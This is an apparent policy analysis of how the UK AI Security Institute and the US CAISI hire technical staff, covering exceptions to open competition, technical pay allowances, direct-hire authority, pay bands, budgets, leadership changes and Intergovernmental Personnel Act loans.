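It is still unclear what share of the staff came in by exception. DSIT's public advertisement *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) offered fixed-term contracts and promised fair and open competition. Anyone who won such a contract in a proper competition was not an exception, however short the contract. But the Commission counts secondments as exceptions even when the person won an open competition. The same advertisement suggested secondment to applicants who didn't meet the civil service's nationality rules, so a foreign researcher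 could have won the competition and still count as an exception.

### How much faster?

Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, credited the new process with enabling the institute to "compete successfully" for specialists in worldwide demand. She may well be right, but neither the Commission nor AISI has published the average time from application to first day, before or after the pilot, to support their claim that hiring became faster.

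The Civil Service Commission (2026) announced in August that it would publish monthly figures on how long it takes to process departments' requests for exceptions. These may help a little, but they won't cover how long AISI takes to interview candidates or how long candidates then wait for security vetting.

AISI's own selection process is fairly long. The 2024 advertisement for software engineers listed up to six stages: a coding test, a take-home technical task and four interviews. *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the institute's careers page, now lists one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews for technical applicants. The shortest version might fit into the week that candidates reportedly expected, but the longest would be very hard to complete in that time.

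A class approval doesn't shorten vetting either. Some AISI roles don't require vetting. For those that do, a Counter Terrorist Check or Security Check usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting usually requires ten. A researcher who has just arrived from California may therefore be unable to get clearance, even after doing very well in every interview.

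The 2024 advertisement ruled out visa sponsorship, but AISI can now sponsor visas for technical staff and hire people of almost any nationality. This change may have brought in more people whom the ordinary route would have missed than the exceptions to open competition did, since an exception is of little use to someone who can't legally take the job.

### When the term ends

The software engineers' contracts were for 18 to 24 months, and DSIT asked applicants to commit to at least 12. Unless AISI extended the contracts or made them permanent, it would have to replace at least half of these engineers every year.

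Exception 1 appointments are difficult to make permanent. Exception 10 allows a department to make a temporary appointment permanent after 12 months, but for people hired under Exception 1 it applies only to the two lowest administrative grades, and AISI's researchers are far above those. The Commission can approve other exceptions in unusual circumstances, but a researcher could not rely on that. Her normal route to a permanent job would be to apply for one in an open competition. AISI would then have only postponed the competition it avoided when it first hired her, and it could lose her if another candidate performed better.

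The Commission usually approves extensions. Across government in 2024–25, it received 49 requests to extend appointments at Pay Band 2 level. It approved 41 as submitted and six in part, and refused two. For lower-paid staff, it received 233 requests to go beyond two years or a previously agreed limit, and refused four. It can also approve a number of extensions in advance through a class approval. But most of the senior requests concerned secondees, who have another employer to return to. A researcher on AISI's payroll has more reason to look for another job while waiting for an answer.

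The five junior technical staff from summer 2024 would have reached the two-year limit by about August 2026. If the 15 people on the 2025 list started around the dates AISI reported them, their terms will end between spring and autumn 2027. AISI reported six of them on the same day in October, so several may finish at about the same time. The Commission's list doesn't record whether people stay after their terms end.

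AISI's careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. The page gives no reason why either man left his role, so it's unclear whether fixed terms were the cause.

AISI could reduce the disruption by planning early. The Civil Service Commission's *Appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2026) praises the Department for Business and Trade for reviewing each exception three months before it expires. That would probably be too late for AISI, because the average British hire takes more than three months even before vetting, so the post would usually stand empty for a while.

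### People the team already knows

The Taskforce found several of its first researchers through its chair's contacts, and exceptions to open competition make it easy for AISI to keep hiring that way. If AISI doesn't have to advertise a job, it may hire someone its staff know from a previous company or university. A better candidate outside that circle might never hear of the vacancy, and would have no formal way to object because the Commission's complaints procedure covers only competitions.

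The Commission has found problems of this kind elsewhere in government. In 2024, after several appointments attracted public interest, it reviewed 550 exceptions that departments had approved themselves that July and August. The Commission was largely satisfied, but some departments had not properly explained why they chose a particular person. Others had appointed people for the full two years without explaining why they couldn't hold a competition sooner. The Commission told departments to record how they had found each appointee. By March 2026, 52% of the organisations it regulates had fully carried out its recommendations and the rest had partly done so.

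AISI's main defence is its selection process. Several rounds of technical tests and interviews make it hard to hire a friend who can't do the job. But they don't show whether somebody else would have done better, which is what an open competition is meant to find out.

The Commission also relies on publishing the names of appointees. Anyone can look up the people on its lists and see where they used to work, which should discourage the most embarrassing appointments. But the lists don't show how AISI found these people or how many others it interviewed, and they omit most junior staff, whose names DSIT withholds as personal data.

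Advertising every post publicly would deal with the problem more directly, because people without friends at the institute would have a chance to apply. The Commission's review recommended that departments find people as openly as possible even when they use an exception. AISI could still save the time that a formal ranking takes by interviewing people as they apply and hiring the first who meets its standard.

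## The UK AI Security Institute: a pay allowance for technical staff

An exception to open competition lets AISI make an offer sooner, but the candidate may still refuse it because of the salary. For technical jobs, AISI therefore adds a "technical talent allowance" to a base salary on the normal civil-service scale, for a total of up to £145,000 a year. The allowance lets AISI pay an engineer more than a manager without giving her a manager's grade.

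AISI explains on its *Careers* page that the allowance is part of employees' regular pay and that they can spend it however they like. The main practical difference from base salary is that it doesn't count towards their pensions.

### The five levels

AISI advertises five levels of technical pay. The table compares two of its job advertisements, *Cyber Security researcher* and the newer *Expression of Interest*, which was online in August 2026 and is for researchers who work on controlling AI agents.

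| Level | Total pay | Earlier base | Earlier allowance | Base since 2026 | Allowance since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
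| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

In spring 2026, AISI raised base salaries by between 8.5% and 11.6% but cut the allowance by the same number of pounds, so the totals did not change. It still used the old base salaries in April, when it advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager*, and had switched to the new ones by June, when it advertised for a *Software Engineer*.

AISI used to pay Level 7 staff a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, so the allowance was 53% of the total. It is now 49%. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so AISI can promote someone from Level 6 to Level 7, the top level, by raising only their allowance.

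In April 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, already offered total pay of £105,000 to £135,000 for Levels 5 and 6. Base salary was £54,710, so a recruit at the top of the range received an allowance of £80,290. AISI has since moved almost £20,000 of that allowance into base salary, but the highest total it advertises for Level 6 is still £135,000.

The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary and excludes the allowance. On the earlier Level 7 base, it was about £19,900 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it had covered the full £145,000. The higher base introduced in 2026 raises the contribution to about £21,600, so a Level 7 recruit gains roughly £1,700 a year in pension contributions but no extra pay. The contribution is still about £20,000 a year less than it would be on the full £145,000. Because the scheme promises a pension linked to pensionable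 pay and does not build up a personal pot, that gap measures the government's saving more exactly than the employee's loss.

In its programme manager advertisement, AISI's department promised a pension contribution of £24,624, which is 28.97% of the whole £85,000 package. The same percentage of the base salary alone would have been about £12,300. A standard form probably applied the percentage to the wrong figure, but a candidate comparing job offers would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

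### Who has to approve it

Departments can already pay a skills-based allowance to staff in recognised digital, data and cyber jobs under the government's digital and data pay framework. AISI's jobs fall outside this framework because, according to the advertisements, they require in-depth expertise in frontier AI safety and advanced AI systems.

The drawback is that the cost of introducing or raising an allowance outside the digital framework counts towards the limit on how much a department may add to its pay costs in a year. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) sets that limit at 3.5% and exempts allowances under the framework. These rules cover staff below the senior civil service, and AISI's technical employees seem to be among them, since the base salary at Levels 6 and 7 is typical of Grade 6.

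The department decides how to divide the 3.5% among its staff, and its minister approves the plan. The department could give AISI's researchers a large rise, but other civil servants would then have to accept smaller ones. The 2026 change in AISI's base salaries avoided this problem. Total pay stayed the same, and the limit excludes employer pension contributions, so the change costs nothing under the Cabinet Office's method of counting.

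To exceed the limit, a department must send the Cabinet Office and the Treasury a business case, which normally goes to the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister responsible for public spending. The case must show that the department has exceptional recruitment or retention problems, that low pay is causing them and that they seriously threaten its work. The department must also find savings that cover the cost in the medium term. Officials can approve a case without a minister only if it covers fewer than 500 staff and exceeds the limit by less than one percentage point. For 100 researchers earning £105,000 on average (invented figures), one percentage point is worth £1,050 each, which would hardly affect anyone's decision about a company's job offer.

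HM Treasury separately controls the highest salaries. Its *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) requires the Chief Secretary to approve a new appointment in central government if total pay exceeds £174,000. This total includes allowances but not normal employer pension contributions. AISI's top level, at £145,000, is below the threshold.

The margin was only £5,000 until July 2025, when the threshold rose from £150,000, as Markson (2025) reported in *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*. AISI hasn't explained why it chose £145,000, but avoiding the need for the Chief Secretary's approval is a plausible reason. Since the change, it could have offered up to £29,000 more without that approval, but it hasn't raised its top advertised salary. Something else must be holding pay down, perhaps the department's own limit or a wish not to widen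 the gap with other staff.

Some AISI staff may earn more than the advertised maximum. AISI writes that "most offers" fall between £65,000 and £145,000, but the Treasury can approve a higher range in case an exceptional candidate appears, and it forbids departments to advertise that range. Approval takes at least three weeks after the request reaches the Treasury, and the department's accounting officer has to agree first. Civil Service World's *Departments get greater freedom to raise senior salaries without ministerial approval* describes a later change that lets departments pay a new appointee up to 5% more without the Chief Secretary's approval. The change applies only to roles for which the Chief Secretary has approved pay before, so it would not help AISI create its first job at that level.

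AISI can also bring in highly paid people on secondment from companies. When deciding whether pay needs approval, the Treasury counts only the part of the salary that the public body reimburses. If a company lends AISI someone who earns £250,000 and asks for £100,000 back, the Chief Secretary does not need to approve the pay. But the company would be paying most of the salary of someone who might test its models.

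The Cabinet Office sets pay for the senior civil service centrally. Its *SCS Pay 2026/27 Practitioner Guide* (2026) requires departments to agree any departure from that year's approach in advance. This matters more for AISI's directors than for its engineers.

It is unclear from AISI's advertisements whether it can reduce or withdraw an allowance after someone starts. That depends on each employee's contract. Under the digital framework, departments assess staff skills every year, but AISI's allowance isn't part of that framework and may work differently. For someone on a 24-month term, AISI could in any case offer less when the term ends.

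### What other employers pay

AISI pays very well by public-sector standards. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in late 2023 that the new institute was offering £85,000 to £135,000 when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a more useful comparison because it also needs technical researchers. In August 2026 it advertised a fixed-term post in its defence and national security directorate at £45,505 to £51,241. AISI's lowest technical level starts almost £14,000 above the top of that range.

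The gap with AI companies is harder to measure. The Stack found that OpenAI and DeepMind did not give salaries in their job advertisements at the time, so it cited a 2018 newspaper report that OpenAI was paying researchers over $1 million. That figure is old and may apply only to a few top researchers. Hogarth's remark that companies offered candidates ten times as much to stay was about the Taskforce's early months. Neither is a reliable guide to what a typical AISI engineer could earn elsewhere in 2026, though many of the people AISI most wants could surely earn more than £145,000.

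### Did the money bring people in?

AISI has hired people at these salaries. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) includes Benjamin Hilton, as Head of Alignment, and Arathi Mani, a research engineer. AISI now reports more than 100 technical staff on its *About* page, up from about 90 in August 2025. One of its research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms.

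None of this shows that they came for the money. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks AI models' safeguards, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The same report points to access to unreleased models as a likely attraction. In April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model. Researchers at Anthropic can study that company's unreleased models, but researchers at AISI can study those of several competing companies.

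The Civil Service Commission and Jade Leung credited the new hiring process rather than pay. The Commission has no role in setting salaries, so it would naturally emphasise the hiring process, which it knew about. AISI also kept growing while its advertised pay totals stayed the same, which suggests that its other attractions matter a great deal but does not show that it could have grown without the allowance.

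Pay and mission probably work together to attract staff. Suppose a researcher would give up half of a company salary to work on public safety with early access to models. If AISI offers her £145,000, she will choose it over any company offer up to £290,000. If it offers only the base salary of £74,605, she will turn it down for any company offer above about £149,000. On these assumptions, the allowance matters most for people whose company offers fall between those two figures. It makes no difference to someone with a £1 million offer, who would have to care far more about the mission to accept either salary.

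AISI could measure the effect of visas separately from that of pay. It sponsors visas for technical staff, but the department ruled out sponsorship for the programme manager, even though that job came with a technical allowance. AISI could compare applications for that job with applications for similar jobs open to sponsored workers, and so estimate how many more candidates sponsorship attracts at the same pay. It could also ask everyone who refuses an offer why. It has not published either kind of evidence.

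AISI has not published vacancy or departure rates for its technical staff. Its job board had eight entries in October 2026, but at least four invited expressions of interest and may not be for vacant posts. The Cabinet Office announced Leung's new role in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), but no public evidence links her move, or the departures of Irving and Gal, to pay.

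A 2026 advertisement for an *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* is the best sign that the allowance has not solved the problem. The job covers the technical allowance, retention and "non-standard reward approaches", which AISI calls top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. This doesn't prove that turnover is high, since an employer may worry about retention before many people leave. But the job also involves collecting data on pay and the labour market, which AISI's department would need if it asked the Treasury for permission to pay more.

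### Objections to the allowance

The pay lead would earn £44,620. A Level 4 technical employee has a similar base salary but receives £85,000 to £95,000 in total, about twice as much. Policy colleagues may reasonably resent this, since a test result is of little use until somebody turns it into advice for ministers. The usual defence is that the allowance pays for scarce skills and leaves everyone on the same base scale. The government accepts this reasoning for its other digital specialists.

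The defence of the allowance depends on how well AISI separates technical jobs from others. The programme manager, who could earn up to £135,000, would mainly plan and coordinate the work of other teams. AISI asked for enough technical knowledge to work credibly with engineers, a much lower standard than the expertise it cites as its reason for staying outside the digital framework. It may well need to pay that much for a good programme manager. But if jobs like this qualify, managers elsewhere in AISI have a strong incentive to describe their vacancies as technical.

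Another objection is that company pay will outgrow the fixed bands. AISI could afford to raise them. It receives £66 million a year, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026. An extra £29,000 for each of 100 technical staff would cost £2.9 million a year before pensions and payroll taxes, or about 4% of the £66 million. But the rise would amount to at least 20% of those employees' pay, far above the 3.5% limit, so the department would have to take the money from other people's pay rises or win the Treasury's approval.

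The allowance also depends on rules that the Cabinet Office rewrites every year, and on the department AISI belongs to. In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, so the department that writes the pay guidance now also has to apply it to AISI. This may make it easier for AISI to get its case heard, but other departments would notice if the Cabinet Office treated its own staff more generously.

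Ian Hogarth, still AISI's chair, had a different worry about the move, warning in Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. If researchers do leave AISI over the next year, its managers will need to find out whether they left over pay or the reorganisation, because the Treasury will approve higher pay only if pay was the cause.

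## The US institute at NIST: direct-hire appointments

The American institute at NIST can hire under what US law calls direct-hire authority, which lets it appoint any qualified applicant without first working out who is best. It still has to advertise the job, whereas Britain's AISI can use an exception to appoint someone without advertising. The US institute was using direct-hire authority for technical posts by November 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, and continued to do so as CAISI. By the end of September 2026, NIST had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

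### From shortage to appointment

Direct hire requires a finding that an agency has either a severe shortage of candidates, meaning too few qualified people apply, or a critical hiring need, meaning the work can't wait. In an advertisement for CAISI's Agent Security team, which studies attacks on AI systems that can act on their own, NIST cites a "severe shortage of candidates". A shortage is a longer-lasting basis than the urgency behind AISI's exceptions, because AI specialists may remain scarce for years.

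The agency must then announce the job publicly. The AI Safety Institute took applications for NIST's *IT Specialist (AI) Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* (2024) from 13 to 20 November. That is about as long as an ordinary federal advertisement runs, so direct hire saved little or no time at this step. But researchers who knew nobody at the institute could apply, which a British exception doesn't guarantee.

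Next, personnel staff check whether each applicant meets the minimum requirements. For these jobs, NIST counts experience, including unpaid work, but not degrees. A self-taught researcher who has spent a year finding ways around AI models' safeguards can therefore qualify, provided that the staff understand what she did.

NIST hires these researchers as IT specialists, so they must show experience of machine learning but also of customer service and attention to detail, which seem out of place. Congress told OPM in 2020 to create an occupation for AI work or update an existing one. Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* reports that GAO found OPM had only partly done this, and that OPM thought a single AI occupation would not suit every agency.

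Finally, the personnel office sends the names of all qualified applicants to the selecting official, who can choose any of them. In an ordinary competition, the agency would rate the qualified applicants and the official would choose from those at the top. Veterans' preference would also move eligible former members of the armed forces up the list, and the official could not easily pass over one of them for a non-veteran. Neither rule applies under direct hire, but federal employees who are losing their jobs still come first if the agency rates them as well qualified.

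This freedom may improve the choice of recruits more than it speeds up hiring. Most federal competitions rely on applicants' ratings of their own skills, so a modest engineer can rank lower than she should. A technical manager who sees all 20 applications is more likely to notice her. But the manager also gets an unscreened list, which could include hundreds of qualified people if the advertisement is popular. That may be one reason CAISI's newer advertisements limit résumés to two pages.

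As with AISI's exceptions, favouritism is harder to detect without a ranking, because the hiring file need not show whether another applicant was better. Public notice lets outsiders apply but doesn't guarantee that the hiring official will consider them seriously.

The Institute for Law & AI found that even American hiring routes without competition take three to six months on average. NIST's job advertisements give no start dates, so they can't show whether its AI institute hired faster.

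### What direct hire leaves in place

A direct hire still has to be a US citizen, pass a drug test and satisfy the government that she is suitable for federal employment. If her work requires a security clearance, she has to wait for that too. Within 30 days of starting, and every year afterwards, she must file a confidential financial disclosure on Form OGE-450. This doesn't delay her first day, but ethics officials may not learn what shares she owns until she has begun work. The ordinary conflict-of-interest rules apply to her in full.

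Direct hire doesn't raise an appointee's salary, and it can't create a vacancy. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists all six of the centre's teams as "not hiring at this time". They include the Agent Security and Frontier Assessment teams, for which NIST had earlier advertised direct-hire jobs, so the authority currently saves no time for those teams.

### NIST's authority and the government-wide one

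The hiring authority in NIST's advertisements is separate from the one OPM gave the whole government around the end of 2023. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told OPM to help agencies hire specialists. According to Government Executive, OPM responded by authorising direct hire for IT specialists, computer scientists and engineers working on AI, and for management and programme analysts at certain grades. It also let agencies make temporary appointments of up to two years for non-technical work that supported the hiring effort, such as onboarding new AI staff.

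OPM's memo set both permissions to last through 2028, though OPM could end direct hire earlier. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That removed the instruction to hire but did not automatically cancel the direct-hire authority, because a law passed by Congress gives OPM the power to grant such authorities. It is unclear whether OPM has since withdrawn the authority.

The institute seems to have made direct-hire appointments under an authority specific to NIST, since its advertisements refer to a shortage at the agency. In an advertisement for the AI Safety Institute, NIST said recruits would evaluate models in compliance with Biden's order. After the change of president, NIST dropped the reference to the order from its CAISI advertisements but kept the sentence about direct hire word for word.

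### Pay bands and advertisements

Most white-collar federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades (GS-1 to GS-15) with ten steps each. NIST instead puts its scientists and engineers in five broad pay bands and links their raises to performance. Since one band covers several steps, and often more than one grade, a manager has more freedom to set a starting salary or reward good work without a promotion.

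The institute advertised technical jobs in the top two bands, IV and V. Band IV requires a year of experience at the level of GS-12 or above, and Band V a year at GS-14 or above, so the bands begin at roughly GS-13 and GS-15. In November 2024, salaries across the two bands ranged from $103,490 to $191,900. At $1.30 to the pound, the top salary is about £148,000, close to the £145,000 that AISI advertises. NIST's figure is all ordinary salary, with no separate technical allowance.

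NIST kept the same two bands in its CAISI advertisements, including one from NIST for the Frontier Assessment team, which measures what American and foreign models can do. The work and the terms changed more:

| | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | CAISI, Agent Security | CAISI, Frontier Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Testing models and their safeguards | Research on attacks against AI agents; security guidelines | Evaluating US and foreign models; tracking international competition |
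| Experience for Band IV | Generative AI, safety testing and joint projects | Any one of AI software, machine-learning research or cybersecurity | Machine learning or software engineering, with research or system-building |
| Résumé | No page limit | Two pages | Two pages |
| Maximum extension without a new competition | Four years | Four years | Four years |
| After a trial period | No written certification mentioned | Job ends unless NIST certifies its value | Job ends unless NIST certifies its value |

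The Agent Security team made it easier to qualify by accepting any one of three kinds of experience, so a security engineer who had never trained a model could apply. The AI Safety Institute had wanted applicants who already understood generative AI and had tested systems for safety problems, which very few people outside AI companies had done in 2024.

NIST also became less flexible about where people work. In 2024 a recruit could live anywhere in the United States. CAISI now generally requires staff to come to its offices in Washington or San Francisco, with some exceptions. The San Francisco office makes it easier to recruit from companies in the area, but a researcher in Boston, for example, would now usually have to move.

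Even the top Band V salary may be too low for the most senior people. In May 2026, the Washington think tank IFP estimated CAISI's costs. It assumed a typical salary of $195,200 for technical staff, which was the highest General Schedule salary in Washington in 2025. It expected senior researchers and team leaders to need higher salaries, which NIST could pay only under special authorities.

### Everyone on probation at once

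New federal employees usually serve a probationary or trial period, during which the government can dismiss them much more easily than established staff. Only a minority of staff at a large, old agency are in this period at any moment, but almost everyone at the AI Safety Institute was, because it had done most of its hiring within about a year.

Probationary status put jobs at risk from the first day of Trump's second term, when an OPM memo suggested that agencies consider dismissing probationary employees. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes virtually all of the institute's staff as probationary and the memo as an existential threat. By early March the feared dismissals had not happened at the institute, and OPM had added a paragraph to the memo saying that it was not ordering agencies to fire anyone.

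Slower hiring would have protected some of these people, but only by leaving the institute with fewer staff in 2024. A new body that hires quickly will always have a period when most of its employees are easy to dismiss. Short appointments make part of that risk permanent. In a body of constant size, about a sixth of the staff are in their first year at any time if people stay for six years on average, and about half are if people stay for two. NIST's four-year limit would put the share at a quarter or more, unless staff moved to longer appointments.

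The rules have since become stricter. According to the CAISI advertisements, recruits may have to serve a one-year trial, after which their employment ends unless NIST certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". NIST may consider the agency's needs and the government's goals as well as the recruit's performance. A good engineer could therefore lose her job because the government's priorities had changed, or because a manager forgot to certify her.

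This is an awkward offer to make to someone with a secure job. A researcher leaving a company gives up her salary and perhaps unvested shares, which she would have received only by staying longer. Her new job may end after a year through no fault of her own. NIST could reduce the risk by deciding on certification several months early, but it could not promise her the result before she accepted the job.

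### Ten million dollars

CAISI's budget limits its size more than any hiring rule does. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government agencies' technology. The loan covered two years, so IFP estimated that CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026.

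IFP estimated that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. The table shows how many such employees various budgets would support if CAISI spent all the money on them. The real numbers would be lower because CAISI also has to pay for computing and outside contractors.

| Budget | Annual amount | Technical staff at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation alone | $10 million | 28 |
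| 2026 appropriation and half the loan | $15 million | 42 |
| Amount in the House bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | 57 |
| NIST's plan for 2027 | $28 million | 80 |
| IFP's estimate for all of CAISI's assigned tasks | $84 million | 240 |

NIST's careers page describes CAISI's teams as small but doesn't give a headcount, and AP calls the whole centre tiny. Based on IFP's costs, the 2026 budget could have supported roughly 40 people at most, compared with around 250 at AISI. That estimate may miss people whom CAISI doesn't pay. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers as well as federal employees, and other organisations can lend staff.

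The loan may explain the hiring freeze on the careers page. NIST last updated that page on the final day of fiscal 2026, when the period covered by the loan also ended. Without new money, CAISI's budget would have fallen by about a third. The freeze could have another cause, such as the changes in leadership, but a centre that expected such a cut would have good reason to stop recruiting.

The administration has asked Congress to increase CAISI's funding. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), a set of slides from June, shows it rising from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, though IFP gives the request as $27 million. Funding for NIST's laboratory programmes would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, according to the same slides. CAISI would therefore be hiring while other parts of NIST faced cuts, and staff there might reasonably object if CAISI also paid more.

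Even $28 million would cover only a limited version of the centre. IFP estimated that CAISI needed $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and set simple standards, and $84 million to carry out all the tasks assigned to it under the administration's AI Action Plan. IFP wants the government to spend more on AI expertise, so it had an incentive to define those tasks broadly. But the larger estimate is plausible because it would fund a technical and support staff similar in size to AISI's.

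### Leaders who did not stay

A quick appointment can also cause trouble inside an agency. In April 2024 the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, named Paul Christiano, who had advised Britain's Taskforce, as the AI Safety Institute's head of AI safety. The department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, lists him among five new leaders joining the director, Elizabeth Kelly.

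A month earlier, the technology site VentureBeat had reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment because they feared his links to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. The report relied on anonymous sources, so it is hard to know how many people objected or how serious the threats were. An open contest would have given the department some evidence that he was the strongest candidate, though it might not have satisfied the objectors, whose complaint was largely about his views.

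In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, and dropped him within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes no detailed reason. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had chosen another direction, which doesn't show whether his work at Anthropic played a part. AP describes him as hired and then fired, but the department's wording doesn't make clear whether he had formally started.

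If his Anthropic background was the reason, the harm to CAISI goes beyond the loss of one director. It needs people who understand the most advanced models, and most of them have worked at a handful of companies. Anyone from Anthropic who considers a job at CAISI now has to wonder whether that experience will count against them. AISI, by contrast, made Jade Leung its chief technology officer after she left OpenAI.

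The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, after three months. This was the centre's second change of leadership in that time, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the centre's acting director. CAISI still had no permanent leader when AP published its report in November.

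Raman is formally in charge of the centre, but he also has to run the rest of NIST, and the centre's teams need a leader who can negotiate access to unreleased models and defend their budget. The White House may now take over part of this work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

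A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change hope it will bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics fear political appointees will soften or suppress its findings. AP reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why the centre no longer released reports on the safety of particular AI systems. CAISI did help to write the guidance on AI incidents that ExecutiveGov described, but that guidance contains general advice for companies and no information on how any model performed.

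The move could help or hurt recruitment. Some specialists would like to be close to decision-makers. Others would join a technical agency to publish their results, and would see little reason to accept a government salary if they couldn't. Moving three senior people out of a staff of perhaps 40 would also leave the remaining teams noticeably less experienced.

### The bill to make CAISI permanent

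A Commerce Secretary can currently rename CAISI, change its mission or close it without a new law, as the changes since 2025 partly show. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) would give the centre a firmer position by establishing it in statute. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 with four co-sponsors, including the Democrat Valerie Foushee.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously later that month. The bill still has to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the President. It would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The authorisation wouldn't itself provide any money, so CAISI's funding would still depend on a separate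 decision each year.

According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, the bill would give the government three months from becoming law to name a director. The centre could also hire up to 15 technical experts at high executive pay rates. Those posts would make a real difference to a staff of around 40, but at a centre of AISI's size they would cover only the team leaders and a few leading researchers.

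A three-month deadline would help only with the first vacancy. The department filled the post twice in April 2026 alone, but had difficulty keeping a director. PolicyRisk's summary includes no fixed term for the director, no limits on the grounds for dismissal and no protection for staff in their trial year, so employees could still be easy to remove even if a law made the centre hard to abolish.

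The House Science Committee has not settled how large the centre should be. A committee list shows that Obernolte offered and withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire enough technical experts for its work. FedScoop reports that he withdrew a proposal to raise the centre's funding to $100 million, which may be the same amendment. He said nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more than $20 million, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the $100 million.

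CAISI may not stay at NIST. A draft by the House Science Committee (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the centre to another part of the department or make it a separate agency. Either change could affect recruitment, because the pay bands and the shortage finding in the centre's job advertisements are specific to NIST. A new agency would need equivalent powers from its first day, or it would have to fill its posts through the ordinary competition that direct hire was meant to avoid.

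## Staff on loan to US agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) also lets any executive agency borrow specialists from universities and some other organisations without holding a competition. CAISI could still use the IPA if it left NIST, but it would lose access to NIST's direct-hire authority. An IPA assignment resembles a British secondment, except that companies can't lend staff.

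### Who can lend, and for how long

The federal regulation *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2006) allows US agencies to borrow staff from state, local and tribal governments, American universities and colleges, federally funded research centres and certain non-profits. A non-profit qualifies only if one of its main functions is providing services such as research, advice or education to governments or universities. It must send the agency its founding documents, bylaws and proof of tax status.

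The Institute for Law & AI expects two non-profits that study dangerous AI behaviour, Redwood Research and METR (formerly ARC Evals), to be eligible to lend staff. It is unsure about OpenAI, which has both non-profit and for-profit parts. Other AI companies can't take part, even if they are public benefit corporations, and independent researchers have no employer to lend them.

A researcher on loan must have worked in a career position at the lending organization for at least 90 days. OPM's guidance page for agencies, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, excludes students who work as research or teaching assistants. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who paused his PhD to become the first frontier AI researcher in the British department, would probably not have qualified.

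An assignment can last up to two years, and the parties can extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years, the researcher must return to the lending employer for at least 12 months before another assignment. A gap of 60 days or less between assignments doesn't restart the four-year count.

Either the agency or the lender can end the assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible. It also ends automatically if the researcher leaves the lender. A researcher who changed universities during an assignment would therefore need 90 days in the new job before it could lend her.

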